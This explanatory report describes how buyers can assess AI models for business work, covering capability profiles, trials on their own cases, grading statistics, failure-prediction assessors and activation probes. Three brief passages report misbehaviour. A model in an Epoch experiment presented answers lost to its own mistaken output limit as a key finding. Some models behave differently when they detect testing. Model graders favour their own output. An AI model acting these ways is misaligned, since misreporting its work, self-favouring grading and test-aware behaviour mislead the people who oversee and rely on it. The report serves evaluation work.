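The formula predicts results from capabilities, so a tester who has only the results must work backwards. Prunty and colleagues do this with measurement layouts, a statistical method that John Burden and others proposed in 2023. The method starts with a broad range of plausible values for each capability, then gives more weight to the values that would make the model's actual pattern of right and wrong answers likely. If a model fails items that need a lot of planning, whether or not they need much knowledge, the estimate for planning falls and the estimate for knowledge changes little. The final estimate for each capability is a range, which stays wide if few items test that capability.

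The study began with 18 capabilities from psychology, such as working memory and planning, which differ from ADeLe's 18 scales. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated items from 22 existing benchmarks, and the final set had 19,535 items. The researchers dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings didn't agree well enough. They merged the other 16 into eight broader dimensions because many of the demands tended to occur together. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but it gives every capability within a dimension the same level, so the profile can't show that a model is good at one and bad at another.

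Nobody knows a real model's true capabilities, so the researchers tested the method on 20 artificial models. They chose each model's capabilities, simulated its answers to all the items and checked whether the program could recover the capabilities from the answers. With τ = 1, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84 over the eight dimensions, with a low of 0.76, compared with an average of 0.79 and a low of 0.61 for plain averaging.

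The test also showed that a profile of a single model can mislead. If every capability rises by one and the intercept α falls by one, all the forecasts stay the same, so it's impossible to tell from the results whether the model is more capable or the intercept is higher. When the program estimated a separate intercept for each artificial model, it recovered each model's relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the correlation for their overall levels was only 0.12, and it ranked pairs of models by suitability correctly just 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With one intercept for all 20 models, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98 and the share of pairs ranked correctly rose to 90%. A buyer should therefore compare overall levels only between models profiled together.

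Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that this test checks only whether the method is consistent with itself. They used the same formula to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the method would have looked good even if real models followed a different rule. They also chose τ = 1 because it made the capabilities easiest to recover, so that choice is not evidence of how real abilities combine.

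They then profiled six real systems: three Gemini models from Google, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. The profiles had similar shapes. Knowledge of facts was generally the strongest dimension, with capability averaging 5.6. Planning and simulating actions averaged 2.0, reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal averaged 1.2, and keeping track of objects averaged 0.3. The models differed most in combining and managing information and in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.3 and the next best model 2.4.

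In raw scores, the six systems got 59% of the items that required factual knowledge right, and 57% of those that required planning. The percentages are so close because almost every item required both. The gap between the estimates of 5.6 and 2.0 therefore comes from the demand ratings and the formula, and it is only as trustworthy as they are. No item reached level 5 on any dimension, so an estimate of 5.6 lies beyond anything the test measured. The three weakest dimensions were also the ones whose estimates were hardest to separate from the others.

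### From capabilities to suitability for a job

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees in six areas of work, from warehousing to programming. They received 539 responses and kept 410 after quality checks. Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

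In this approach, employees answer questions about their own work, which they know well, instead of guessing what an AI system can do. The answers also stay useful when a new model comes out. People recruited through companies and people recruited online gave very similar responses, which suggests that the survey measured something about the work itself.

The shares of points become weights. If w₁ is the weight of capability 1, c₁ is the model's level on it, and so on, then

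log suitability = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

This is the default version of a general formula, which has a setting, p, that controls how much weak capabilities count, much as τ does in the forecasting formula. A buyer chooses p to suit the job. A low value is appropriate where every important capability has to be good enough.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The order of the other four models changed little, except in social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini led those four. Most activities drew on the same core of planning, memory and language, so the models usually ranked in a similar order. An employer choosing between these six models would therefore have learned little more from the activity scores than from an overall ranking.

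These suitability estimates may be more useful for choosing between tasks. The researchers multiplied each activity's suitability by its importance to workers and found that research, administration and data analysis were the most promising uses. At one company, based on 35 responses, communicating and researching stood out. Problem solving and computer use were just as central to the work there, but the models were less suited to them. Some of these estimates are rough. For example, only about 20 people rated coding.

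The main weakness is that importance is different from difficulty. Writing a simple confirmation email depends almost entirely on language but demands very little of it. To see the effect, take the earlier model, with 3.5 in language and 2.0 in planning, and suppose employees give language 60% of the weight and planning 40%. The log suitability is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.9, however difficult the planning is. The forecasting formula, with τ = 1 and language still at level 2, gives very different answers:

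| Planning level that the job demands | Log suitability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 77% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 9% |

Prunty and colleagues say that their scores are comparative, not probabilities of success. They suggest using the scores to decide what to try first, much as an employer uses an aptitude test to shortlist candidates who will still need a probationary period. This is reasonable as long as nobody skips the trial because of a high score. The researchers did not check the scores against results at work.

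The authors discuss two other limits of the survey. People may give too few points to abilities they use automatically, such as keeping track of objects, because they don't notice them. A model may also do a job differently from a person. Human programmers, for example, rely on planning and learned routines, while a model may succeed largely by matching patterns. The authors think that only a comparison with results from real use can show where this matters.

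### Rating the buyer's own cases

Prunty and colleagues would have preferred to rate the demands of work directly, with the rubrics used for the test items. They used importance weights because employees don't have time to rate every case and most jobs have no ready collection of cases. But a buyer that does have a collection, such as an insurer with thousands of old claims letters, could have a language model rate a few hundred of those cases on ADeLe's scales, which are available on the project's website (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *ADeLe v1.0*).

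The insurer would also need the candidate model's profile. If nobody has published one, the insurer can run the model on the items. Zhou and colleagues made a shorter set of 6,179 items that produces nearly the same profiles as the full set. Suppose the profile gives the model an ability of 4 in applied knowledge, which includes law and medicine, and 30% of the letters are at level 5 on that scale. The insurer can expect the model to fail on more than half of those letters, and could have its staff handle them instead. If only 2% of the letters are at level 5, the weakness matters little because it affects few of them.

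Matching a profile to a job works only for the kind of material and system that the test covered. Both studies used mainly text, so the profiles are of little use for predicting how well a model reads scanned forms. Prunty and colleagues also tested models without the tools and external memory that many products add. These can make up for a weakness. For example, a program can record the state of a task so that the model doesn't have to remember it.

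Even with perfect ratings, two cases with the same demands get the same forecast. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if the model answered only one of them correctly. The insurer could learn from a profile that a model will struggle with complicated medical claims, but the insurer would have to run the model on real letters to discover that the model also misreads simple letters whenever the date comes first.

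## Testing on the buyer's own cases and deciding which to hand over

Running a model on letters that begin with the date is the surest way to find out whether it misreads them. A buyer with a file of past cases can run this kind of test before signing a contract. The results give a direct estimate of how often the model fails at the job and can help predict which future cases are safe to hand over.

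### Defining an acceptable result

The buyer should decide what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the model's output. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried AI systems on several parts of Ho's job for *How close is AI to taking my job*. Ho counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice. The systems failed every task. One moved part of an article onto a newsletter site but botched the footnotes.

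Epoch has since built a larger test on the same principle. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six leading models did on five kinds of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. Graders used the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average.

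Epoch could not hand over 65% of the work on the strength of this average, because Hong and colleagues say that every result would have needed revision or been unusable if an employee had submitted it. A model that met the whole checklist on 65% of tasks and none of it on the others would have had the same average and been far more useful. A buyer should therefore count acceptable results as well as points. Some of the faults were easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

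Epoch now partly automates chart-making, which was part of one task, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch also dropped chart-making from the test for this reason, so the published averages leave out work that a model already does well.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager at Epoch choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5.2, which was clearly better at Epoch's work. Results also varied by task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but in research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their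 first attempt and miss the main findings.

### Choosing the cases and fixing the system

The test cases should be drawn at random from the buyer's own files, within each type of case. A type can be based on anything likely to affect the result, such as language, length or kind of customer. If staff pick "typical" examples by hand, they may leave out the smudged scans and rambling letters that cause trouble. A buyer with several prediction tasks needs a separate trial for each, as Ren and colleagues conclude, even if all of them use the same customer records.

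The buyer then fixes the whole system: the exact version of the model, the prompt, the effort setting, the tools, the documents it can look up and any fallback model. Changing any of these after the trial could change the results.

Most buyers will try several prompts before choosing one, and the chosen prompt's test score can overstate how well it works. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each giving the right result on 85% of cases in the long run, and the buyer tries each one on a different sample of 100 cases. By luck alone, the highest score will be about 92%. Using the same 100 cases for every prompt makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The buyer should choose the prompt on one set of cases and keep another set unseen until the final test.

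*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents in an industrial setting that worked this way. Entrants developed their systems on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then tested them on a hidden set. The correlation between public and hidden scores for carrying out the tasks was −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1. Thirteen pairs of scores are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation, but in this competition the public scores didn't help identify the systems that did best on the hidden tasks.

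### Grading and repeating

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model produced an answer, or which model it was. Mixing in some work by the buyer's own staff shows whether the standard is realistic, since people make mistakes too. Graders also need the right answer where there is one. In the experiment with Boston consultants, graders who didn't have the right answer found the AI-assisted advice more persuasive even when it was wrong.

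Grading by hand is slow, so a buyer may want a language model to do it. RAND, an American research organisation, tested five ways of building such a grader, including a single rubric and a separate judgement on each criterion. Whichever design the buyer uses, people need to check a sample of the grader's decisions. If a is the true accuracy of the model on trial, s is the share of good answers that the grader passes and f is the share of bad answers that it passes, then

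measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose the grader passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so the buyer doesn't learn about three in ten errors. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 88.5%, which is close only because the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score 75.5%, so the measured gap between the two models is 13 points instead of 20.

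*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a contest for systems that answer questions about the EU's AI Act, and shows how to check a grader with modest effort. The organisers reviewed 50 of the grader's decisions by hand. They drew some at random and others from cases where the grader had failed an answer or had given different verdicts in three attempts. Concentrating on doubtful decisions finds the grader's mistakes faster, but it also makes the grader look worse than it is overall, unless the buyer reweights the results. The random sample is still needed because it can include bad answers that the grader consistently passed.

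A model should not grade its own work against a rival's. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

The buyer should also run each case several times, sometimes with different wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) divides questions into those a model gets right under every wording, under only some, and under none. Suppose that out of 100 cases a model always gets 80 right, never gets 10 right, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its average is 85%. With five independent tries at each case, it will succeed at least once on about 90, but every time on only about 80. The higher figure is relevant to a designer who can pick the best of five drafts, while an insurer that has to treat identical claims identically should go by the lower one.

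### What a sample can prove

If a share p of n independent, representative cases comes out right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × square root of (p × (1 − p) / n).

If a model gets 270 of 300 cases right, p is 0.9 and the margin is about 3.4 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 86.6% and 93.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin of one point would take about 3,500. A model that fails on a case once is likely to fail on it again, so running the 300 cases five times each does not produce 1,500 independent cases.

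The formula is useless when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the model makes no errors on 300 cases, the upper bound on its error rate is the 1% mentioned earlier, but if it makes none on 30, the bound is about 9.5%. So if only 30 of the 300 cases are of a rare type, the buyer can be confident that the overall error rate is low, but the model could still be failing on nearly one in ten cases of that type.

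The buyer can learn more about rare types by testing extra cases of each. In the invented example below, a firm tests 300 invoices. The last column gives the margins of error it would have had if the sample had matched its normal mix, with 240 typed invoices, 45 handwritten and 15 in a foreign language.

| Type of invoice | Share of the work | Right / tested | Accuracy | Margin | Margin with the normal mix |
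|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80% | 144 / 150 | 96% | ±3.1 | ±2.5 |
| Handwritten | 15% | 75 / 100 | 75% | ±8.5 | ±12.7 |
| Foreign-language | 5% | 40 / 50 | 80% | ±11.1 | ±20.2 |

The model got 259 of the 300 invoices right, or 86%, but that is too low a forecast because the sample contains a larger share of difficult invoices than the firm's normal work. Weighting the accuracy on each kind of invoice by its share of the work gives 92%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. A sample with the normal mix would have had a margin of about 3.1 points, so the firm learned more about its rare invoices without making the overall forecast less precise.

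If a buyer divides the results into 20 groups, about one will look unusually good or bad by chance, and dividing them further will produce more such groups. A surprising result in one group therefore needs to be checked on a fresh sample from that group.

When comparing two models, the buyer should run both on the same cases and look at the ones where only one model succeeded. Suppose that out of 300 cases, there are 20 that only model A gets right and 10 that only model B gets right. Model A is then 3.3 percentage points ahead. But if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the buyer has only a weak reason to prefer A.

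Forecasts made without any testing tell a buyer much less than a small test would. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) had Claude estimate the accuracy of AI systems on public benchmarks from each system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. The estimates were about as accurate as those from grading four to eight answers. Such an estimate might help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but a morning of grading would provide more information. The estimates may be less accurate for a private task, because the systems and benchmarks in the study all predated the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, which may have learned something about the results. On hidden benchmarks, in trial runs of a forecasting competition, the method's Brier score before any graded answers was roughly 0.20, about a fifth better than the 0.25 from always forecasting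 50%.

### Predicting which cases will fail

A model with 90% accuracy can still be useful for a job that demands 98% if the buyer can tell which cases not to give it. An assessor trained on the model's trial results can help identify those cases.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a model and its assessor as a pair, because scoring the assessor alone would reward a model that always fails. The assessor must judge each case without seeing the model's answer, so it can reject a case before anyone pays to run the model on it.

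To score a pair, the researchers reject cases in order, starting with those the assessor considers least likely to succeed. The accuracy-rejection curve shows the model's accuracy on the remaining cases as the share of rejected cases rises. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If the researchers reject 400 cases and the model gets 588 of the other 600 right, the curve rises from 90% with no rejections to 98% with 40% rejected. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of cases the buyer can keep without exceeding a chosen error rate. If keeping more than 600 cases would push the error rate above 2%, the region at that limit is 60%.

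By this measure, the less accurate model can be the better choice. In an illustration from Pacchiardi and colleagues, system A gets 66% of the questions right and system B gets 50%, but B's assessor predicts B's results much better than A's assessor predicts A's. Their Brier scores are 0.029 and 0.132, where lower is better. At error limits of 1%, 5% and 10%, B and its assessor are the better pair.

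The experiments covered 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o. For each model, the researchers trained 12 assessors, combining four ways of converting a question's text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. This gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and tested them on other questions from it.

Most of the assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. With a 20% error limit, the leading pairs of model and assessor could keep a good share of the questions, but the best model's error rate was only 25% before any questions were removed. At a 10% limit the share kept fell sharply, and at limits below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so a buyer should compare them at the error rate its job allows.

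The researchers also tried the assessors on BIG-Bench-Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks. The regions were smaller there, and different pairs did best. So an assessor can stop being useful when the cases change, which is also when the model is most likely to perform unexpectedly.

These assessors were kept simple to serve as a baseline, and the models are now old. A firm would also have better clues than the wording of an exam question, such as which customer sent an invoice, whether the page is a scan and how often its clerks have had to correct similar invoices.

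### What stronger predictors predict

Later assessors, including those built on demand levels, have done better, at least on familiar material. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only information available before the agent starts a software task. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on tasks not used in its training, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. This score is within the range achieved by systems that monitor the agent as it works.

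A predictor can get a high AUROC just by scoring easy tasks above hard ones, even if it can't distinguish the attempts at a given task that will fail from those that will succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task. The predictor gives every attempt at the easy task one score and every attempt at the hard task a lower one. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ties on 18 pairs and gets one wrong. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

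Knowing how difficult a case is may be enough for a buyer deciding which cases to give to a model, but it doesn't help someone decide when to stop an agent halfway through. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore compares attempts at the same task and at the same step. If the steps differed, an agent's confidence could seem informative merely because successful attempts were closer to the end.

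A buyer who will run the model on every case anyway can let the predictor see the model's output, which PredictaBoard's rule forbids. *PIE* (2025), which estimates the quality of free-form text, notes that predicting quality before there is any output saves computing but is harder. Its method needs only past inputs, outputs and scores, with no knowledge of how the model works.

Consistency across repeated runs is another clue to whether a model will succeed. *GraphACM* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of a set of tasks, including simulated household chores and online shopping, and measured how consistent their actions were. Across three small and mid-sized models, consistency predicted whether an agent would succeed in at least half of its attempts with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for the agents' stated confidence. A buyer can use this method without knowing the right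 answer to a new case, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and the improvement over asking the agent how confident it is was small. The method was weakest on the shopping tasks.

### When selective review pays

An error limit makes assessors easy to compare, but most firms care about cost. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Each error that gets through costs $200. Reviewing a case costs $5 and, we assume for now, catches every error. An assessor passes 600 cases, 12 of which are wrong, and sends the other 400 for review.

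| Policy | Reviews | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Review the 400 that the assessor rejects | 400 | 12 | $4,400 |
| The same, if 20 of the passed cases are wrong | 400 | 20 | $6,000 |

Almost all of the saving comes from having any review. Reviewing the 600 cases the assessor passed would cost $3,000 at $5 each, the same as 15 errors at $200 each. Selective review is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than 15 of those cases are wrong, an error rate below 2.5%. Compared with reviewing every case, it saves a further $600 if the assessor lets 12 errors through and loses $1,000 if it lets 20 through.

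An AUROC that looks good can easily fall short of this. The table below assumes that the forecasts for right and wrong results form two bell curves of equal width. It shows the results first with 600 cases passed, then with the number of passed cases that costs the firm least.

| Assessor's AUROC | Errors if 600 cases pass | Total cost | Cheapest number to pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
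| 0.70 | 34 | $8,800 | 50 | $4,900 |
| 0.75 | 27 | $7,400 | 130 | $4,800 |
| 0.84 | 15 | $5,000 | 330 | $4,100 |
| 0.87 | 12 | $4,400 | 400 | $3,900 |

With an assessor that scores 0.70, about the best result in PredictaBoard, the firm would save roughly $60 on a $5,000 bill, which might not cover the cost of building the assessor. With one that scores 0.84, it would save close to $900. The cheapest policy is to pass a case only if that particular case has less than a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so even with the strongest assessor in the table, the firm should pass 400 cases, not 600.

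The firm also has to know how many errors the assessor lets through, and a trial may not measure this precisely enough. If 12 of 600 passed cases in a trial were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.5%, and selective review might cost anywhere from $3,200 to $6,200 per 1,000 cases. With the same observed rate of 2%, the firm would need to check about 3,000 passed cases to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below 2.5%. It should not reuse cases from training the assessor or choosing the cut-off, because the result would look too good, just as the score of the best of 20 prompts does.

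Human reviewers also miss errors, which strengthens the case for using the assessor. If they catch only 80% of errors, reviewing everything costs $5,000 for the reviews plus $4,000 for the 20 errors they miss, or $9,000 in total. Selective review leaves 12 errors unreviewed, and reviewers miss about 18 more, for a total cost of about $7,900. Selective review now saves about $1,100 rather than $600, because each review catches fewer errors on average. But both options cost much more than they would with perfect reviewers, and a firm that had assumed perfect reviewers might find it cheaper to do the work without the model.

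If an error cost $20 instead of $200, reviewing nothing would cost $2,000 in errors, while reviewing everything would still cost $5,000. The firm should then review only cases with at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

### Running a pilot

The last step before handing over real work is a pilot, in which the model handles incoming cases while staff still check every result. A pilot can show how long corrections take and whether staff stop reading carefully after a hundred good answers in a row, which a trial on old files can't.

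The pilot is also the first test on new cases. An insurer that tested a model on last summer's claims may meet burst pipes in the winter, a new form or a new kind of policy. If only the mix of claim types has changed, the insurer can reweight its accuracy figures by type, but it has no figure for a type that wasn't in the test. It can get some warning before the pilot by saving the most recent months' claims for the final test, instead of a random selection, because the change from older to newer claims resembles the change it will face.

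Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The evidence mainly concerns conduct, such as whether a model follows rules and stays within limits. It gives little reason to think a model reads invoices more accurately during a test, so the problem matters more for an agent with access to payments or customer records. Buyers can remove the most obvious clues by sending test cases through the same channel as ordinary work, without labels or tidy formatting that mark them as a test.

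When the pilot ends, the firm should keep checking a random sample of the cases it passes without review, or it will hear only about the errors that customers report. It should also test again when the vendor updates the model. In the example above, checking one passed case in 20 would cost $150 per 1,000 cases, but it would be slow to reveal a rise in errors. After 10,000 cases, the firm would have checked 300. It should expect to find about 6 errors at the original error rate, where the assessor saves money, or 10 at the higher rate, where it loses money. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

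## Reading signs of success or failure from a model's activations

The assessors described so far evaluate a case by its wording or the demands it makes. A probe instead checks the activations the model produces as it processes the case for patterns that tend to come before mistakes. Probes are the interpretability tool closest to what a buyer needs, because they give a forecast for each case without requiring an explanation of how the model works.

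### How to build a probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a model's programs would work before the model had written them. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights that anyone can download, and the test used 444 programming tasks. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text of each task, stop before it writes anything, and record its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer of Qwen3-4B holds 2,560 numbers at that point.
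2. Let the model write its program, and label the task 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen3-4B passed 178 of the 444.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the activations and labels of 80% of the tasks.
4. Test it on the other 20%. Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure with 50 random splits and averaged the results.

If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the logistic regression forecasts

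chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …))).

The fitting program chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the forecasts match the labels as closely as possible. For example, if there are only two activations, 1.5 and 0.4, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and the constant is −0.3, then the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the forecast is 67%.

A real probe has far more weights than this. With 2,560 weights and only 355 training tasks, a regression can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, and then fail on new tasks. Di Cicco therefore compressed the activations into fewer numbers and penalised large weights. The program also used only the training tasks to choose which layer to read, because picking the layer with the best test score would overstate how well the probe works on new tasks.

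The probe had an average AUROC of 0.881, while a predictor that used only prompt length reached 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that prompt length could explain, the probe still reached 0.842. But prompt length is a weak baseline. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested other models on tasks from the same benchmark, and a predictor based only on how often words appear in the prompt scored as high as 0.86. Di Cicco's tasks also ranged from easy to hard, so the probe may have partly picked up difficulty that was visible in the text.

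A buyer who wants to act on the probabilities, not just the ranking, should also calibrate them. Lugoloobi and colleagues do this with Platt scaling, a second logistic regression with only two numbers to fit. If s is the probe's raw score, the corrected chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B))), where A and B are fitted on cases that were not used to train the probe.

### From trivia to mathematics

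Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on others. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion weights and an even simpler probe than logistic regression. It takes the average activations before right answers, subtracts the average before wrong answers, and calls the result the correctness direction, w. A new question with activations h then scores

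score = (h − m)·w / (length of w),

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. The further a question lies towards the "right" side, the higher its score.

The researchers trained the probes on trivia questions and tested them on new trivia and on five other sets. For comparison, they trained assessors on the same trivia, using only numbers that represent the question's text, and asked the models to state their confidence. These are the average AUROCs for the six models:

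| Test questions | Probe | Text assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text assessor was slightly better than the probe on trivia, but its performance dropped much more when the questions changed. It had probably learned which trivia topics the models were weak on, which is little help with questions about birth years, while the probe had learned something more general.

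On the word problems, however, every method was close to guessing. Probes can still work on mathematics, since the trivia probe did well on simple sums and probes trained on mathematics problems also work on problems of that kind. For one small mathematical model, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes averaged 0.84 across three tests, including GSM8K, compared with 0.64 for word frequencies. The activations therefore contain signs of success on such problems that a probe trained on trivia doesn't find.

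Long reasoning is a bigger concern for buyers of current models. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible, non-linear probe scored 0.76 at the highest level. But it was much worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed over repeated attempts, so it isn't a dependable remedy. The linear probe's decline may be partly because a probe that reads only the question can't detect mistakes that arise during the reasoning.

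### Reading the start of the reasoning

A probe can also be used after the model has begun to work. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it artificial logic questions and read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer.

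On 412 such attempts, 45 of which went on to give a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a common measure of confidence, scored only 0.515. The length of the prompt and the number of logical steps required scored 0.686 without any activations. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens scored 0.770, but its difference from the probe is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. When Kirin counted the first final answer in each attempt instead of the last, the trained model's score fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777.

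Kirin then ran 1,164 harder questions to separate the probe's signal from question difficulty. Word probabilities and features of the question together scored 0.681, the activations alone scored 0.683, and all three combined scored 0.734. The gain of about 0.05 from adding activations could be due to chance.

Difficulty can't explain everything, however. Kirin also compared right and wrong attempts at the same logic puzzle, and the probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A firm whose model misreads the same invoice one time in six needs this kind of forecast, and the stated confidence of the household agents described earlier failed to provide it. But a simple predictor based on word frequencies did equally well on the same pairs (75%), and the result may not extend beyond logic puzzles. On school word problems, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 53% of 253 pairs,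 which is consistent with guessing.

### What activations add to the visible text

Probes look most impressive next to weak rivals. The rows below come from different tasks, so only the differences are comparable.

| Rival without activations | Rival's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, logic questions | 0.515 | 0.758 | +0.243 |
| Prompt length, programming | 0.657 | 0.881 | +0.224 |
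| Text assessor, new trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| Trained reader of the same text, logic questions | 0.770 | 0.758 | −0.012 |

The value of activations to a buyer who already has a good predictor depends on how much adding them improves it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this for two models on cybersecurity questions. Their baseline combined the text of the question and answer, word probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for detecting invented catalogue numbers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain could not have been much larger, because the catalogue number alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models.

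Other comparisons had similar results. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe's signal across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), forecasts of correctness from activations were at most about three percentage points better than forecasts from features of the prompt, a difference within the noise.

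Much of what a probe reads may be the question's difficulty, which another model's activations would reflect just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size. They used each model's own activations, and separately those of the other models reading the same question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. On ordinary test sets, the other models' activations were generally about as good, partly because the models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When the researchers looked only at questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones.

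A firm that rents a closed model can't see its activations, but it can run the same cases through an open model and use that model's activations to predict whether the closed model will succeed. The method doesn't rely on the closed model having private knowledge of itself. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, used this method for 11 large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their predictor had an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best predictor that used ready-made text embeddings (numbers that represent the text). The open model's size may not fully explain this advantage. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, compared an open model with a text-embedding model of the same size, and the embedding model predicted success worse on every dataset.

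In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 cases, 100 errors, $5 reviews and $200 mistakes, moving from 0.804 to 0.856 would lower the minimum cost from about $4,450 to $3,970, again assuming bell-shaped scores. The extra computing is modest. Milios and Pal's stand-in has four billion weights and processes a prompt in 19 to 28 milliseconds on one high-end chip. But a stand-in can't be expected to reveal faults specific to the model the firm rents, and both studies used benchmark questions, not business documents.

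### Moving a probe to another task

The main weakness of probes is that they may stop working when the task changes, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took probes trained on one reasoning task and tested them on others, using 25 tasks in all. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the two tasks were of the same type, such as two about time, and 0.65 when they were of different types. Probes trained on arithmetic reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types.

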